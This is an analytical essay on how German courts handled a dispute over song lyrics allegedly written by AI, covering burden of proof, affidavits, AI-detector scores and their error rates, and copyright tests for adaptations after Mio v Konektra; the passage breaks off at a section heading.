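A court can reach full conviction without an eyewitness. LG München I (2025) decided GEMA's ordinary lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court had to determine whether OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, which nobody can see by looking at a model. According to Morgan Lewis, the court considered this proved because simple prompts produced output that matched songs in the training data. In a main lawsuit over the lyricist's text, a court could similarly infer human authorship from drafts, messages and witnesses. That would be harder, however, because the Munich judges could compare two texts, and no such comparison can show whether a person wrote a line.

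In a main lawsuit, the lyricist would bear the burden of proving that a person wrote the lyrics. If the judges heard everyone and still could not decide, she would lose. The performer would therefore not have to convince them that a machine wrote the lyrics.

### Honest authors without drafts

These rules can be hard on honest writers. Many people write lyrics in one sitting, on a phone or on paper they later throw away, and never expect to have to explain how they wrote them. Someone who copies the lyrics can now force them to do so by presenting an expert opinion. Those who write alone are in the worst position because they have no producer who can confirm when the text existed. Some may give up a good claim because the loser pays the legal costs.

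In the fast proceedings, the rule is milder than this suggests, because a writer can give the required detailed explanation from memory. Pfitzer recommends keeping dated drafts and notes, but only as something that can help, and the appeal court relied on affidavits and a credit. Drafts are also imperfect evidence, because a dated file shows only that a text existed on a certain day, and a chatbot could have written it. A page with crossed-out lines and abandoned rhymes is more convincing, but a cheat could have a chatbot invent those earlier versions too.

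Putting the burden of proof on the copier would also be difficult. The performer's side would have had to prove how someone else had produced a text at home. Anyone could then put their name on a chatbot's verses and stop others from using them, although the law leaves those verses free for everyone. Only the writer reliably knows what happened, so it is reasonable to ask the writer first.

This answer is less satisfactory for a main lawsuit. A writer who worked alone and kept no drafts may have little to offer except her own word, and she loses if the judges remain undecided. Requiring the defendant to show concrete signs for the accusation would at least spare her from having to answer a baseless one. That is a strong reason for the courts to adopt this requirement, which the Higher Regional Court left open. It would place little burden on an honest defendant, because the Frankfurt courts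 readily accepted an expert opinion as sufficient.

### An affidavit from an interested party

From the performer's point of view, it may have been too easy for the lyricist to prove that she wrote the lyrics. She and her partner, who presumably also wanted her to win, supplied most of the evidence in writing. Someone who had taken the lyrics from a chatbot could sign the same statement.

If the lyricist's affidavit were false, she would face up to three years in prison or a fine under section 156 of the German Criminal Code. If the false statement were merely careless, the maximum under section 161 would be one year in prison or a fine. She would also owe damages for the unjustified injunction. The producer took the same criminal risk with his own statement.

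How much this deters people depends on the chance of getting caught. A prosecutor would have to prove that the text came from an AI, and the text alone will rarely show it. This difficulty leads civil courts to rely on affidavits, but it can also protect a person who lies in one. However, prosecutors can get a court order to search phones and computers, where a chatbot account may still hold the original conversation. The performer could not do this, because a party in a German civil case has no general right to search the opponent's files.

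The judges do not have to believe an affidavit. They can compare it with the other statements and with the dates of the release, and the opponent can file its own affidavits. The performer's side was at a disadvantage because it had not witnessed the events the lyricist described, so it could attack her account only by pointing to inconsistencies or to the lyrics themselves.

If the courts refused such affidavits, a fast ban would be nearly impossible to get, because a text written by one person at home seldom has a neutral witness. Accepting them raises the risk of error, but the ban is provisional, which limits the damage. If the performer thinks the affidavits are false, she can press for a main lawsuit, where the producer would have to answer questions in person.

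## What the expert opinion and the AI detector showed

The performer's side tried to show from the lyrics alone that AI had written them, filing an opinion by an expert whom The Decoder describes as a music specialist. The opinion listed features of the lyrics that supposedly pointed to AI, along with the score from a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. German lawyers call this a private opinion ("Privatgutachten") because one party chooses and pays the expert. Judges must consider it, but they treat it as part of that party's argument, so it carries less weight than a report by a court-appointed expert. Because of the opinion, the lyricist had to explain how she wrote the text, but neither Frankfurt court found it convincing.

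### The signs and the courts' answers

The December accounts by The Decoder and Hogan Lovells mention breaks in the lyrics, formulaic sentences and a lack of poetic quality. Pfitzer's account of the appeal adds the lack of a connecting thread, sentences that make little sense and the detector score.

| Sign in the expert opinion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Logical breaks and inconsistencies | Regional Court: strong signs of AI, but they can equally express artistic freedom, especially in song lyrics |
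| Formulaic sentences | Regional Court: the signs in the opinion do not by themselves show a lack of human creativity |
| No continuous thread, sentences that make little sense | Higher Regional Court: most of the signs make no sense as evidence of AI without further explanation, and an unusual structure with no recurring refrain fits AI poorly |
| Few poetic devices | Higher Regional Court: an AI would sooner use such devices than avoid them, and clumsy use of them does not cast doubt on a human writer |
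| Detector score of 77 percent | Higher Regional Court: impossible to follow |

The two courts reached the same outcome for different reasons. The Regional Court accepted the breaks as strong signs of AI but found the lyricist's own account more persuasive. The appeal judges did not see why most of the signs pointed to AI, and thought that some suggested a human author. A claimant with a less convincing account might have lost in the Regional Court but won on appeal.

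Several of the signs of AI are complaints about quality. The lyricist had published nothing before, and a beginner can easily lose the thread, rely on stock phrases and use hardly any imagery. For these flaws to count as evidence of AI, the expert would have had to show that machines write badly in a different way from beginners.

The signs are also hard to reconcile, since formulaic sentences suggest that a text follows the usual patterns and logical breaks suggest that it departs from them. A text can do both, but then the expert needs to explain why a machine is more likely than a person to have produced that combination.

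### How far the judges' picture of AI lyrics holds up

The appeal court reasoned, broadly correctly, that AI works by recognising patterns and therefore falls back on familiar ones. A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Much of that text is probably lyrics or discussions of them. *Beyond English* (2025), a study of how language models handle copyrighted lyrics, notes that people share song texts widely on social media, forums and lyrics sites, so developers are more likely to train on them. The study also describes rhyme and repetition as typical features of lyrics. A chatbot asked for a song without further details will therefore usually return verses, rhymes and a chorus.

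In *Gewinnbringende(?) Koperation mit KI*, a post on a German synthesizer forum, GegenKlang describes asking an AI for a song about a car rolling down a slope with the spirit of Immanuel Kant in the back seat. After some back and forth, the song had a chorus in rhymed couplets, a separate hook line and a bridge with its own rhyme scheme, but the verses were free and barely rhymed. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but it supports the court on the refrain more than on the poetic devices.

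The court did not take into account that most songs by people also have a refrain. The lack of a refrain is evidence against AI authorship only if AI lyrics lack one less often than human lyrics do. That is probably true when the user doesn't specify a form, since someone writing down her own life story may not think about song form. But a chatbot will also write a monologue about a user's childhood in short, blunt sentences without a chorus if she asks for that, and anyone can delete a chorus afterwards.

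The court's remark that an AI would use poetic devices from its stock of data is doubtful for the same reason. A model can memorise famous lyrics, but it does not normally take its metaphors from a stored collection. It writes plainly or ornately depending on the request, and a chatbot can imitate the lyricist's terse, explicit style.

The Regional Court's view of the breaks seems more out of date. Language models from around 2019 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. By April 2025, when the lyricist wrote her draft, ordinary chatbots could keep a story consistent over far more text than a song contains. Their lyrics were more likely to fail through images that sounded good but meant little on a second reading. If this is what the expert meant by sentences that make little sense, it was perhaps the best point in the opinion, but the expert needed to show it line by line.

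The breaks might also come from someone cutting and rearranging a chatbot's verses. They fit just as well with a person writing about painful memories and revising the text the same day. The Regional Court attributed them to artistic freedom. The lyrics alone give little basis for choosing among these three explanations.

### How a detector reaches its score

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model to calculate how likely each word is, given the words before it. After "I cried myself to", the word "sleep" gets a very high probability and "Hanover" a very low one. The detector uses these probabilities to calculate the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text, because language models tend to write the words that language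 models rate as likely.

*AEyeDE* (2026), a paper that presents a new detector, describes another measure based on the same idea, which uses each word's rank in the model's list of candidates. A text made up mostly of words near the top of the list is more likely to come from a machine.

This method can misclassify human pop lyrics as machine text because rhymes limit the choice of words, many songs contain stock phrases, and a chorus is almost perfectly predictable the second time. The lyricist's text had no recurring refrain and, according to the expert, contained breaks in logic, both of which should make it less predictable. If the Frankfurt detector measured predictability, a high score fits poorly with those observations, although the formulaic sentences could have raised it.

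Other detectors learn from examples. Developers collect texts by people and by AI, convert each text into a long list of numbers that reflects its wording and style, and train a program to separate the two groups. These classifiers can be very accurate on texts similar to their training examples, but they may pick up differences unrelated to writing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found a non-breaking hyphen in 41.7 percent of the texts by gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Few people type this special character, and a classifier that relied on it would miss the same text after someone retyped it.

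With either method, the detector produces a number and flags the text as AI if that number is above a threshold. *NormDetect* (2026) compares two detectors on an AI-written poem in which someone had replaced letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. One detector scored the poem 0.163, below its threshold of 0.200, and missed it. The other scored it 0.590, above its threshold of 0.508, and flagged it. Neither number was the probability of AI authorship, since an AI had certainly written the poem.

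### Why 77 percent is not a probability of AI authorship

The accounts of the case do not name the detector or explain its scale. The 77 percent may be a classifier's raw score, which can be interpreted only against a threshold. It may also be the share of the text that the program attributed to AI, which some commercial tools report. In that case, the detector attributed almost a quarter of the text to a person, which would undermine the defence's claim that the lyrics were entirely AI-generated.

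Developers can adjust a detector so that AI wrote 77 percent of the test texts that score 77 percent. But this holds only for collections with the same proportion of AI texts as the test. In a collection with a lower proportion, the same score is weaker evidence that AI wrote a text.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI lyrics and 10 percent of human lyrics, and 1,000 lyrics are in dispute.

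| Share of disputed lyrics by AI | AI lyrics flagged | Human lyrics flagged | Chance that AI wrote a flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90 percent |
| One fifth | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69 percent |
| One twentieth | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32 percent |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. Most flagged texts in the last row are human because human texts are so much more common there that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of AI authorship by nine, the ratio of 90 percent to 10 percent. Judges who want the final odds therefore also have to estimate the odds before the test.

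Nobody has measured how many disputed lyrics come from AI. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Musik und künstliche Intelligenz* reports that tens of thousands of AI songs appear online every day, but such counts usually refer to the music, so they would include the lyricist's song whether a person or AI wrote the words. Disputed lyrics are also an unusual sample, because someone thought they were worth copying and the dispute was thought worth taking to court.

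Other evidence in the case affects how likely AI authorship seems before the judges consider the detector's result. Judges who believe the affidavits of the lyricist and her producer already think AI authorship unlikely, so they start closer to the bottom row of the table. If they instead considered both origins equally likely, they would have good reason to take a flag from such a detector seriously. The appeal court did not need to reject detectors in general, and nothing in Pfitzer's account suggests that it did.

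The party who commissions a private opinion can also try several detectors and submit the highest score. If five detectors each flag 10 percent of human lyrics and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one flags a given human lyric is about 41 percent. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. There is no indication that the defence did this, but a court cannot rule it out from a single score by an unnamed program.

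### Error rates on song lyrics

The most relevant measurements come from *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Deezer, a French music streaming service. They used 3,704 human and 3,558 AI lyrics in nine languages. Three language models wrote the AI lyrics, using human songs from popular genres as a starting point. The researchers trained classifiers on at most 30 human and 30 AI lyrics per language and tested them on the rest.

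German was among the easier languages to classify. On clean written lyrics, the best classifier scored 97.4 percent for German, 91.3 percent for English and 85.9 percent for Japanese. Each score is the average of the classifier's accuracy on human lyrics and its accuracy on AI lyrics. When a speech recognition program transcribed the words from the recording, the German score fell to 94.6 percent.

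A detector that good would be useful evidence, but not decisive. If its errors on clean German lyrics were evenly divided between human and AI texts, and AI wrote 5% of disputed lyrics, people would still have written about a third of the texts it flagged.

The classifier may also do worse in a case like the one in Frankfurt. The AI lyrics in the test came from Mistral, TinyLlama and WizardLM2, which were less capable than the chatbots the public was using in April 2025. The human lyrics came from a streaming catalogue, and a first attempt by an unpublished writer may look quite different. The test therefore does not measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag beginners, the people most likely to face this accusation.

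A second Deezer study comes even closer to the lyricist's situation. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors could tell human lyrics from AI lyrics when Suno sang both. The best detector based on the transcribed words was right in 90 percent of cases, again averaged over both groups. One that analysed the sound of the singing reached 92 percent. The detectors could therefore usually recognise human lyrics even when Suno made the music.

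A less reassuring test compared human lyrics in their original recordings with human lyrics that Suno sang. People had written all the words, so a detector that responded only to authorship would have scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. The detectors based on transcripts scored 65 to 68 percent. The researchers suspect that the transcripts contain traces of the AI audio, such as a stray "[Outro]" label.

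The expert's choice of text could therefore have affected the score. The performer's side knew the song from Suno's recording, and a transcript of that recording might look more like AI writing than the rough version would. A score for the published song, which may also contain small changes by Suno, would be weak evidence about the rough version the appeal court relied on.

Accuracy also fell on music from a tool that was not in the detectors' training data. The study's combined detector, which uses both the transcribed words and the sound of the singing, dropped from 94.9 percent on Suno songs to 87.9 percent on songs from Udio, a competing music generator. A detector trained only to find traces of AI in the audio dropped from 97.4 to 56.9 percent. That kind of detector would not have helped in Frankfurt, because both sides agreed that Suno had made the music.

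### False alarms on other kinds of text

Studies of other texts show that a detector's false alarm rate depends on its training material. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a Russian-language detector on genres excluded from its training. It wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human news articles, 9 percent of literary prose and 31 percent of texts written to attract search engines. A detector trained without lyrics is also being used on an unfamiliar genre when an expert applies it to a song.

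False alarms can also become more common when a detector moves from the laboratory to real texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a version of the commercial detector Pangram with a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts. On older web pages, which served as the human control group, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained AI text, so the true error rates could be lower. Page templates also seem to have triggered some of the alarms, which would not happen with lyrics.

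Some detectors do well on certain kinds of text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on university application essays written before the release of ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled these essays as AI. False alarms became much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which means that a text is partly by a person and partly by AI. GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also included its low-confidence results. A score of 77 percent could be one of these.

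Detectors can also mistake simple human writing for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a research review, describes a test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the essays, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers. The researchers attributed this to perplexity, because the students used a simpler and more predictable vocabulary. Newer detectors may do better than those in this 2023 test, but a terse song text in everyday words carries a similar risk. AI doesn't reliably use a simpler vocabulary than people. In the Kazakh study, the machine texts had the more varied vocabulary.

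Detectors also do poorly on text that people and AI write together. The review cites a study in which they performed badly on short passages, on texts where a person and an AI took turns writing, and on AI sentences that a person had edited. This makes it hard to use a detector on lyrics that someone has polished with AI or that a songwriter has assembled from a chatbot's suggestions.

Editing can change a detector's score even when no AI is involved. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 pairs of academic texts before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, but the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. An expert who runs the rough and polished versions of a song through a detector could therefore get different results without learning anything about who wrote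 it.

### What a stronger opinion would have to contain

The appeal court objected that it could not follow how the score came about, and Pfitzer concludes that a detector result without an explanation is not enough. To meet this objection, an expert would have to name the program and its version, identify the text it tested, give the threshold, and report how often the program is wrong on comparable lyrics.

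*AEyeDE* recommends judging detectors by how much AI text they catch while flagging only 1 percent of human texts, because false accusations are unacceptable in forensic use. In the bottom row of the illustrative example above, if the detector flagged 1 percent of human lyrics instead of 10, the chance that AI wrote a flagged text would rise from 32 to 83 percent.

In a main lawsuit, a court-appointed expert could measure the error rate for a case like this one. Half the test could be German lyrics that unpublished writers wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For the other half, the expert could ask the chatbots available in April 2025 for songs about a similar life story, with and without a refrain. The test would show how often beginners' lyrics and AI lyrics score at least 77 percent. It would also show whether logical breaks and missing refrains are more common in one group, which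 neither the original expert nor the judges seem to have checked.

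## What Suno's changes to the words did to the claim

The lyricist persuaded the Regional Court and the Higher Regional Court that she had written the draft, but the performer had probably never seen it. The performer knew the published song, and by the time it came out the lyricist had changed the words and Suno probably had too. If Suno had rewritten them heavily enough, the performer might have copied only text that belongs to nobody. Both courts rejected that possibility, but for different reasons.

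### From the draft to the recording

The lyricist did not weaken her claim by editing her own text on the day of the first draft and during production. A writer who revises her own text keeps copyright in the first version and gets copyright in any creative wording she adds.

Most of the changes she says Suno made, to pronunciation, stresses and vocal entries, concern the singing. If the voice comes in half a beat later or stresses a different syllable, the written text stays the same. But smoother pronunciation can alter the text slightly, as when the German "ich habe" (I have) becomes "ich hab" to save a syllable. Music generators can also repeat a phrase or drop a word without being asked.

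The lyricist's later edits are hard to separate from Suno's because both were made during production. If she had based her claim on the published words, she might have had to show line by line which changes were hers.

### The Regional Court and section 23

Under Section 23 of the Copyright Act, anyone who wants to publish an adaptation or other transformation of a work needs the author's consent. A newly created work that keeps a sufficient distance from the original does not count as an adaptation, so publishing it requires no consent.

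The Regional Court applied this provision to Suno's changes and then to the performer's song. According to Hogan Lovells, the court held that changed lyrics, even if AI changed them, can be adaptations covered by the lyricist's copyright if the protected parts of the original remain sufficiently recognisable. Anyone who adapts the lyrics without permission infringes that copyright unless the new version keeps a sufficient distance from the original. Morgan Lewis adds that it made no difference to the court if Suno had in fact changed the words.

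Machine translation is similar. A publisher who runs an English novel through a translation program cannot sell the German text without the novelist's consent, even though almost every word is different. The machine translation creates no new copyright, and the novelist can also take legal action against someone who pirates the German text.

The Munich Regional Court reasoned similarly in GEMA's case against OpenAI, decided five weeks earlier. ChatGPT had reproduced some of the song lyrics with invented changes. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court treated the altered lyrics as adaptations under section 23. It did not decide where copying ends and adaptation begins, because every adaptation also involves copying. An appeal in that case is pending.

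The Frankfurt Regional Court's rule, at least as Hogan Lovells words it, has a weakness because it measures how far the copier's text is from the AI-edited version. If Suno had added a verse of its own and the performer had copied only that verse, her text would be very close to the edited version but would contain nothing the lyricist wrote. Read literally, the rule would give the lyricist a claim over words Suno wrote. The court is very unlikely to have meant that, since it protected the edited version only because of the lyricist's own contribution, but a later court would have to make this explicit.

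### The appeal court and the rough version

The Higher Regional Court compared the rough version directly with the performer's song. In the passage Pfitzer quotes from the judgment, the court explains that important protected elements of the rough version remain unchanged in the published text. The court considered the rough version sufficient to establish the infringement because the elements that give that version its character reappeared in the performer's song.

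The claim did not require the performer to have seen the draft. German copyright protects drafts and unpublished texts if they are creative enough, and someone who copies from a copy still copies the original. The published song is relevant only as the way the lyricist's words reached the performer.

Because the court compared the texts in this way, it did not have to determine how much Suno had changed, who had made which edit during production, or whether the published lyrics as a whole had copyright. Pfitzer regards the last question as the hard one and the court's way of avoiding it as pragmatic.

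The court also did not need to say whether a change made by a machine can be an adaptation. Morgan Lewis concludes from the German decisions that changes based on AI output may count as adaptations only if they are original enough. That is hard to reconcile with the Regional Court's treatment of Suno's edits, which nobody claimed were original. The wording of section 23 supports the Regional Court's approach, because it covers "other transformations" as well as adaptations, and a transformation need not be creative.

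The appeal court's approach covers only what was already in the lyricist's rough version. If she thought of her best line that afternoon, or while the producer was generating the music, it does not help her under this approach. She could also rely on the revised text, but she would then have to show that she wrote the added line.

The approach also requires a draft with enough creative wording, which someone who gives Suno a few keywords and lets it write the verses does not have. Because the lyricist's elements had survived unchanged, the court did not have to decide what happens when they survive only in altered form. A court deciding that question would probably have to return to section 23.

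### How little is enough

The appeal court's view that even a comparatively small part of a work can be enough goes back to the Infopaq judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) of 16 July 2009. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its customers' keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side, producing the eleven-word extracts at issue.

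EU law gives authors control over copies of their work "in whole or in part" but does not specify how large a part has to be. In Infopaq, the Court of Justice decided that copying a part is enough if that part is itself the author's own intellectual creation, as Kangxin's *The upcoming Mio/konektra judgment* explains. Single words are not protected, because a writer's creativity lies in choosing, ordering and combining them. The Court left it to the Danish courts to decide whether particular extracts met this test.

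Infringement therefore doesn't require a minimum number of words. Mondaq reports that in the OpenAI case, the Munich court found an infringement in 15 words of a song lyric. But anyone could copy 15 words of small talk, even if they made up half a verse.

It therefore did not help the performer to point out how much of her song was her own, because writing some verses herself did not excuse copying others. She could have defended herself by showing that every passage she took was too ordinary to be creative, but that is difficult once a court has found the draft's language creative and has seen its characteristic elements in her song.

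### What Mio v Konektra changed in Germany

The Infopaq judgment was mainly about how large a copied part must be, and less about copying a work with changes. The Court of Justice addressed copying with changes in Mio v Konektra (C-580/23) on 4 December 2025, less than two weeks before the Regional Court's judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* places the decision in a long line of cases, starting with Infopaq, in which the Court of Justice worked out the requirements for a protected work because the EU legislature had left them open.

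The judgment arose from two disputes over furniture. A Swedish manufacturer accused the retailer Mio of selling dining tables that closely resembled its own, and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system objected to an identical system from the German online shop konektra. Courts in Sweden and Germany asked the Court of Justice how copyright applies to useful objects.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), judges must decide whether someone has recognisably reproduced creative elements of the protected work. It doesn't matter whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression or how original the older work is.

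German courts had used a different test. In a December 2022 judgment about a display cabinet lamp, the Federal Court of Justice compared the overall impressions of the two designs. The newer design was lawful if its overall impression differed so much that the older one's creative elements faded in it and were no longer recognisable. Bardehle Pagenberg's *The Fender Stratocaster Before The Regional Court Of Düsseldorf* (2026) points out that this test combined overall impression with recognisability. The EU's Court of Justice kept recognisability and assigned overall impression to design law, which protects the look of products.

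On 22 December 2025, the Düsseldorf Regional Court applied the new test to a near-identical copy of the Stratocaster, a 1954 electric guitar. It still considered the guitar's creative elements together, reasoning that a designer's choices often lie in how the elements are combined. Bardehle Pagenberg considers this compatible with the new test. The defendant, a Chinese company selling through AliExpress, had not filed a defence in time, so the court heard no opposing arguments.

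The change matters less for lyrics copied word for word than for reworded ones. When someone copied a passage unchanged, German courts already looked mainly at whether it was creative, so the performer would probably have lost under the old test too. A defendant who had reworded lyrics could previously argue that a new mood, a different narrator and several new verses made the two texts feel entirely different. That argument now helps only if the borrowed elements are no longer recognisable.

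The new rule on the degree of originality also helps the lyricist. German courts had tended to protect works with little creativity only against very close copies, which would have weakened the claim of a beginner whose lyrics an expert had described as formulaic and lacking in poetic devices. Under the new rule, a creative line in a plain text gets the same protection as one in a masterpiece, though a plain text contains fewer such lines.

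A claimant still has to identify the creative choices. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a summary of the judgment, notes that courts must not presume creative choices but must look for them in the object itself. The Frankfurt appeal court did this by pointing to the rough version's terse and striking language.

### What remains open about recognisability

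Kangxin criticised the new test before the judgment, arguing that infringement should depend on whether the copied part is original, not on whether it is recognisable. The court's Advocate General, an adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide, had proposed the recognisability test. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, reports that the judges largely followed the Advocate General.

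In practice, the court's formula requires a claimant to show elements that are both creative and still recognisable. She has no claim over a stock phrase, even if it is easy to recognise, or over a creative image that the copier has changed beyond recognition.

It is less clear who has to recognise the elements. A fan who knows a song well will notice a borrowed line that a judge reading the lyrics for the first time may miss. In its April 2026 judgment on pastiche, the Court of Justice referred to a person "familiar with that existing work" who has the necessary intellectual understanding. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), a post on an intellectual property blog, suggests that this person may also help with the infringement test, which it calls puzzling. If so, a copier could not rely on casual listeners failing to notice the borrowing.

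Another open question, raised in XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection*, is how many creative choices someone must recognisably reproduce to infringe. Infopaq suggests that one passage can be enough if it is creative in itself. The question is harder when someone copies small pieces from all over a text, none of them creative on its own.

XLNC also notes that independent creation remains a complete defence for someone who can prove it. If two songwriters independently write the same line, neither infringes the other's copyright. But according to the CJEU, the mere possibility that someone else could create something similar is no reason to refuse protection. By the same logic, showing that a chatbot can now produce a line like the lyricist's does not help a defendant. The performer had no prospect of proving independent creation, because she had asked for the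 rights to these lyrics.

### Why the photographer in Düsseldorf lost

The Düsseldorf ruling of 2 April 2026, on a photo of a dog under water, shows that a claim can fail under this test even when the defendant used the original directly. The photographer sells underwater portraits of dogs. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, a dog school operator she had once worked with uploaded one of her photos to AI software, asked for a new image and put the result on his website. He ignored her warning letter, so she applied for a preliminary injunction.

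According to D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement*, the first court rejected her application under the second sentence of section 23(1), the rule on sufficient distance. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf could not rely on that rule because it did not regard the AI image as a work.

The dog school operator still won, because the court found that he had taken no protected elements and so did not need the rule. Following Mio v Konektra, it looked for the essential elements of the photo that reflected the photographer's personality. Examples include framing, perspective, lighting and sharpness, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate*. The comic-style AI image had the same subject as the photo but, according to Morgan Lewis, not its specific perspective or dynamic effect. *Copyright liability for AI-outputs*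 (Duhanic, 2026) likewise distinguishes the unprotected motif from the photographer's specific technical execution.

A photographer who arranges an unusual scene also makes creative choices about the scene itself, and another court might protect those choices. That argument is unlikely to succeed for a dog lunging for a toy under water, because the motif is too common in this kind of photography.

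heise online's *AI images in copyright law* expects the decision to leave more room for deliberate imitation of photographs with AI. That seems right for photos of ordinary subjects, because software can easily keep the subject and replace everything else. The order that the photographer wanted was about the finished image, however. Uploading her photo to the software was a separate act of copying, and a ruling that the result is lawful does not automatically make the upload lawful.

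The dog school operator in the Düsseldorf case took the subject but not its execution, whereas the Frankfurt performer took the wording, which in a lyric is the execution. If the performer had asked a chatbot for a new text about a woman with a similar life story, her case would have looked much more like the Düsseldorf one.

### Four lines in three versions

To see how the test might work as a machine changes more of a text, suppose a songwriter drafts four lines about growing up without money. A music tool then produces either a lightly edited version or a complete rewrite.

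| Human draft | Light machine edit | Heavy machine rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Mum sold the piano to pay the rent | My mum sold the piano to pay the rent | We lost the music when the money ran dry |
| I practised on the kitchen table till spring | Practised on the kitchen table till the spring | I played for no one underneath the sky |
| The neighbours banged on the wall for quiet | Neighbours banged on the wall for quiet, quiet | But every knock that echoed down the hall |
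| I took it as my first review | And I took it as my first review | Became applause behind a paper wall |

The songwriter can stop someone from copying all four lines of her own draft, and probably also from copying only the last two. Those two lines have 15 words, as many as the extract in the Munich case, but their protection depends on the joke they make together about a complaint that becomes a review. Swapping a few words would not help the copier. "Next door hammered for silence, and I called it my first review" is still recognisably her joke in her words, so it is an adaptation that needs her consent.

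Her claim does not extend to single phrases or ideas. The first line describes an ordinary event in ordinary words, so anyone could probably use it on its own. Anyone may also write a song about a poor child practising on an imaginary piano.

The light edit hardly affects her claim. The tool added "my", "the" and "and", dropped two small words and repeated "quiet" to fill a bar. Someone who copies this version still takes the joke and images from her draft, so both courts would rule for her. The Regional Court would call the edited lines an adaptation in which her protected elements are still recognisable. The appeal court would find those elements in the copier's song and ignore the edit. She cannot claim the repeated "quiet", but nobody is likely to copy only that.

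Her copyright probably doesn't cover the heavy rewrite, even if someone copies all four lines of it word for word. A court would have to compare the copier's song with her draft, and the song no longer has the mother, the piano, the rent, the kitchen table or the review. The two share only a loose sequence of ideas in which money runs out, someone plays without an audience and a noise turns into praise.

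The songwriter's best argument would be that this sequence is itself creative. German courts protect the plot of a novel beyond its exact wording, and a translation can infringe without sharing any words with the original. But a translation of her lines would still contain the piano, the table and the neighbours. Four lines also contain very little plot, so a court would probably regard what is left as an unprotected idea.

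Someone could then copy every word of her published song, and she could object only if the rewritten wording reflected enough of her own creative choices to have its own copyright. That is doubtful if she simply pressed a button. Her draft would still be protected, but copying the song would not infringe the draft's copyright.

In a case between the light edit and the heavy rewrite, the tool might rewrite the first three lines but leave "I took it as my first review" as it was. The songwriter has no claim against someone who copies only the three new lines, even word for word. If the copier also takes the last line, a court has to decide whether those seven words are creative on their own. Without the neighbours and the wall, they could refer to almost any reaction, so judges could reasonably disagree. Her draft becomes much more important here, because the published song does not show which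 of the four lines is hers.

A copier might also produce the heavy rewrite deliberately, by pasting the songwriter's draft into a chatbot and asking for a version no court would recognise. Comparing the two texts would give the same result. According to XLNC, the defendant's intent is irrelevant unless the defendant has taken original elements. The songwriter could object to the copy made by pasting in her draft, but she would first have to find out about it, and the rewritten song would give her little reason to suspect it.

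## Why the defences based on Suno's terms and on pastiche failed

The performer's side argued that the lyricist no longer held the rights because of Suno's terms of use, and that the pastiche exception permitted the borrowing. The Higher Regional Court rejected the first argument because Suno played no part in the rough version. It rejected the second because the performer's side had not explained how her song engaged with the lyrics.

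### What Suno's users agree to

Suno's terms of service call what a user enters a "Submission" and what the tool makes from it an "Output". Both terms were already in the version of 30 June 2024, according to Coconote's *Key Points from the Lecture on Sunno's Terms of Service*, notes on a music lawyer's talk. The lyrics the producer entered were a submission, and the finished recording was an output.

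Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* explains that users keep their rights in what they submit but give Suno's maker a broad licence to use it, including for its AI models. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks online terms, quotes the licence as worldwide, non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable. The company may copy, change and distribute the material and let others do the same. Neon Music points out that the licence applies on both free and paid plans and covers lyrics a user wrote without help from the tool.

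Suno's rules on output depend on the user's plan. In May 2024, The Conversation's *AI can make up songs now, but who owns the copyright* reported that Suno kept ownership of songs made on the free plan and allowed only non-commercial use with a credit to Suno, while paying subscribers could own their songs. The accounts closest to spring 2025, when the lyricist wrote her text, describe the 2024 terms, which may have changed before the producer used the tool.

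The current terms, in force since 3 September 2026, are similar. According to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, free users may use their songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes and must credit Suno, while subscribers own what they generate. Tech Jack Solutions quotes the clause for subscribers, in which Suno assigns them "all of its right, title and interest" in any output it owns. Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music* quotes a more cautious explanation from December 2025, that even users with commercial rights "generally are not considered the owner of the songs". The two statements are compatible because Suno can transfer only the rights it has, and it may have none if no person composed the music.

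The accounts of the case do not mention which plan the producer used. If he used the free plan, he probably broke his contract by releasing the song through DistroKid. Suno's maker could complain about that, but the breach would not give the performer any right to the lyrics.

### Why the lyricist kept her copyright

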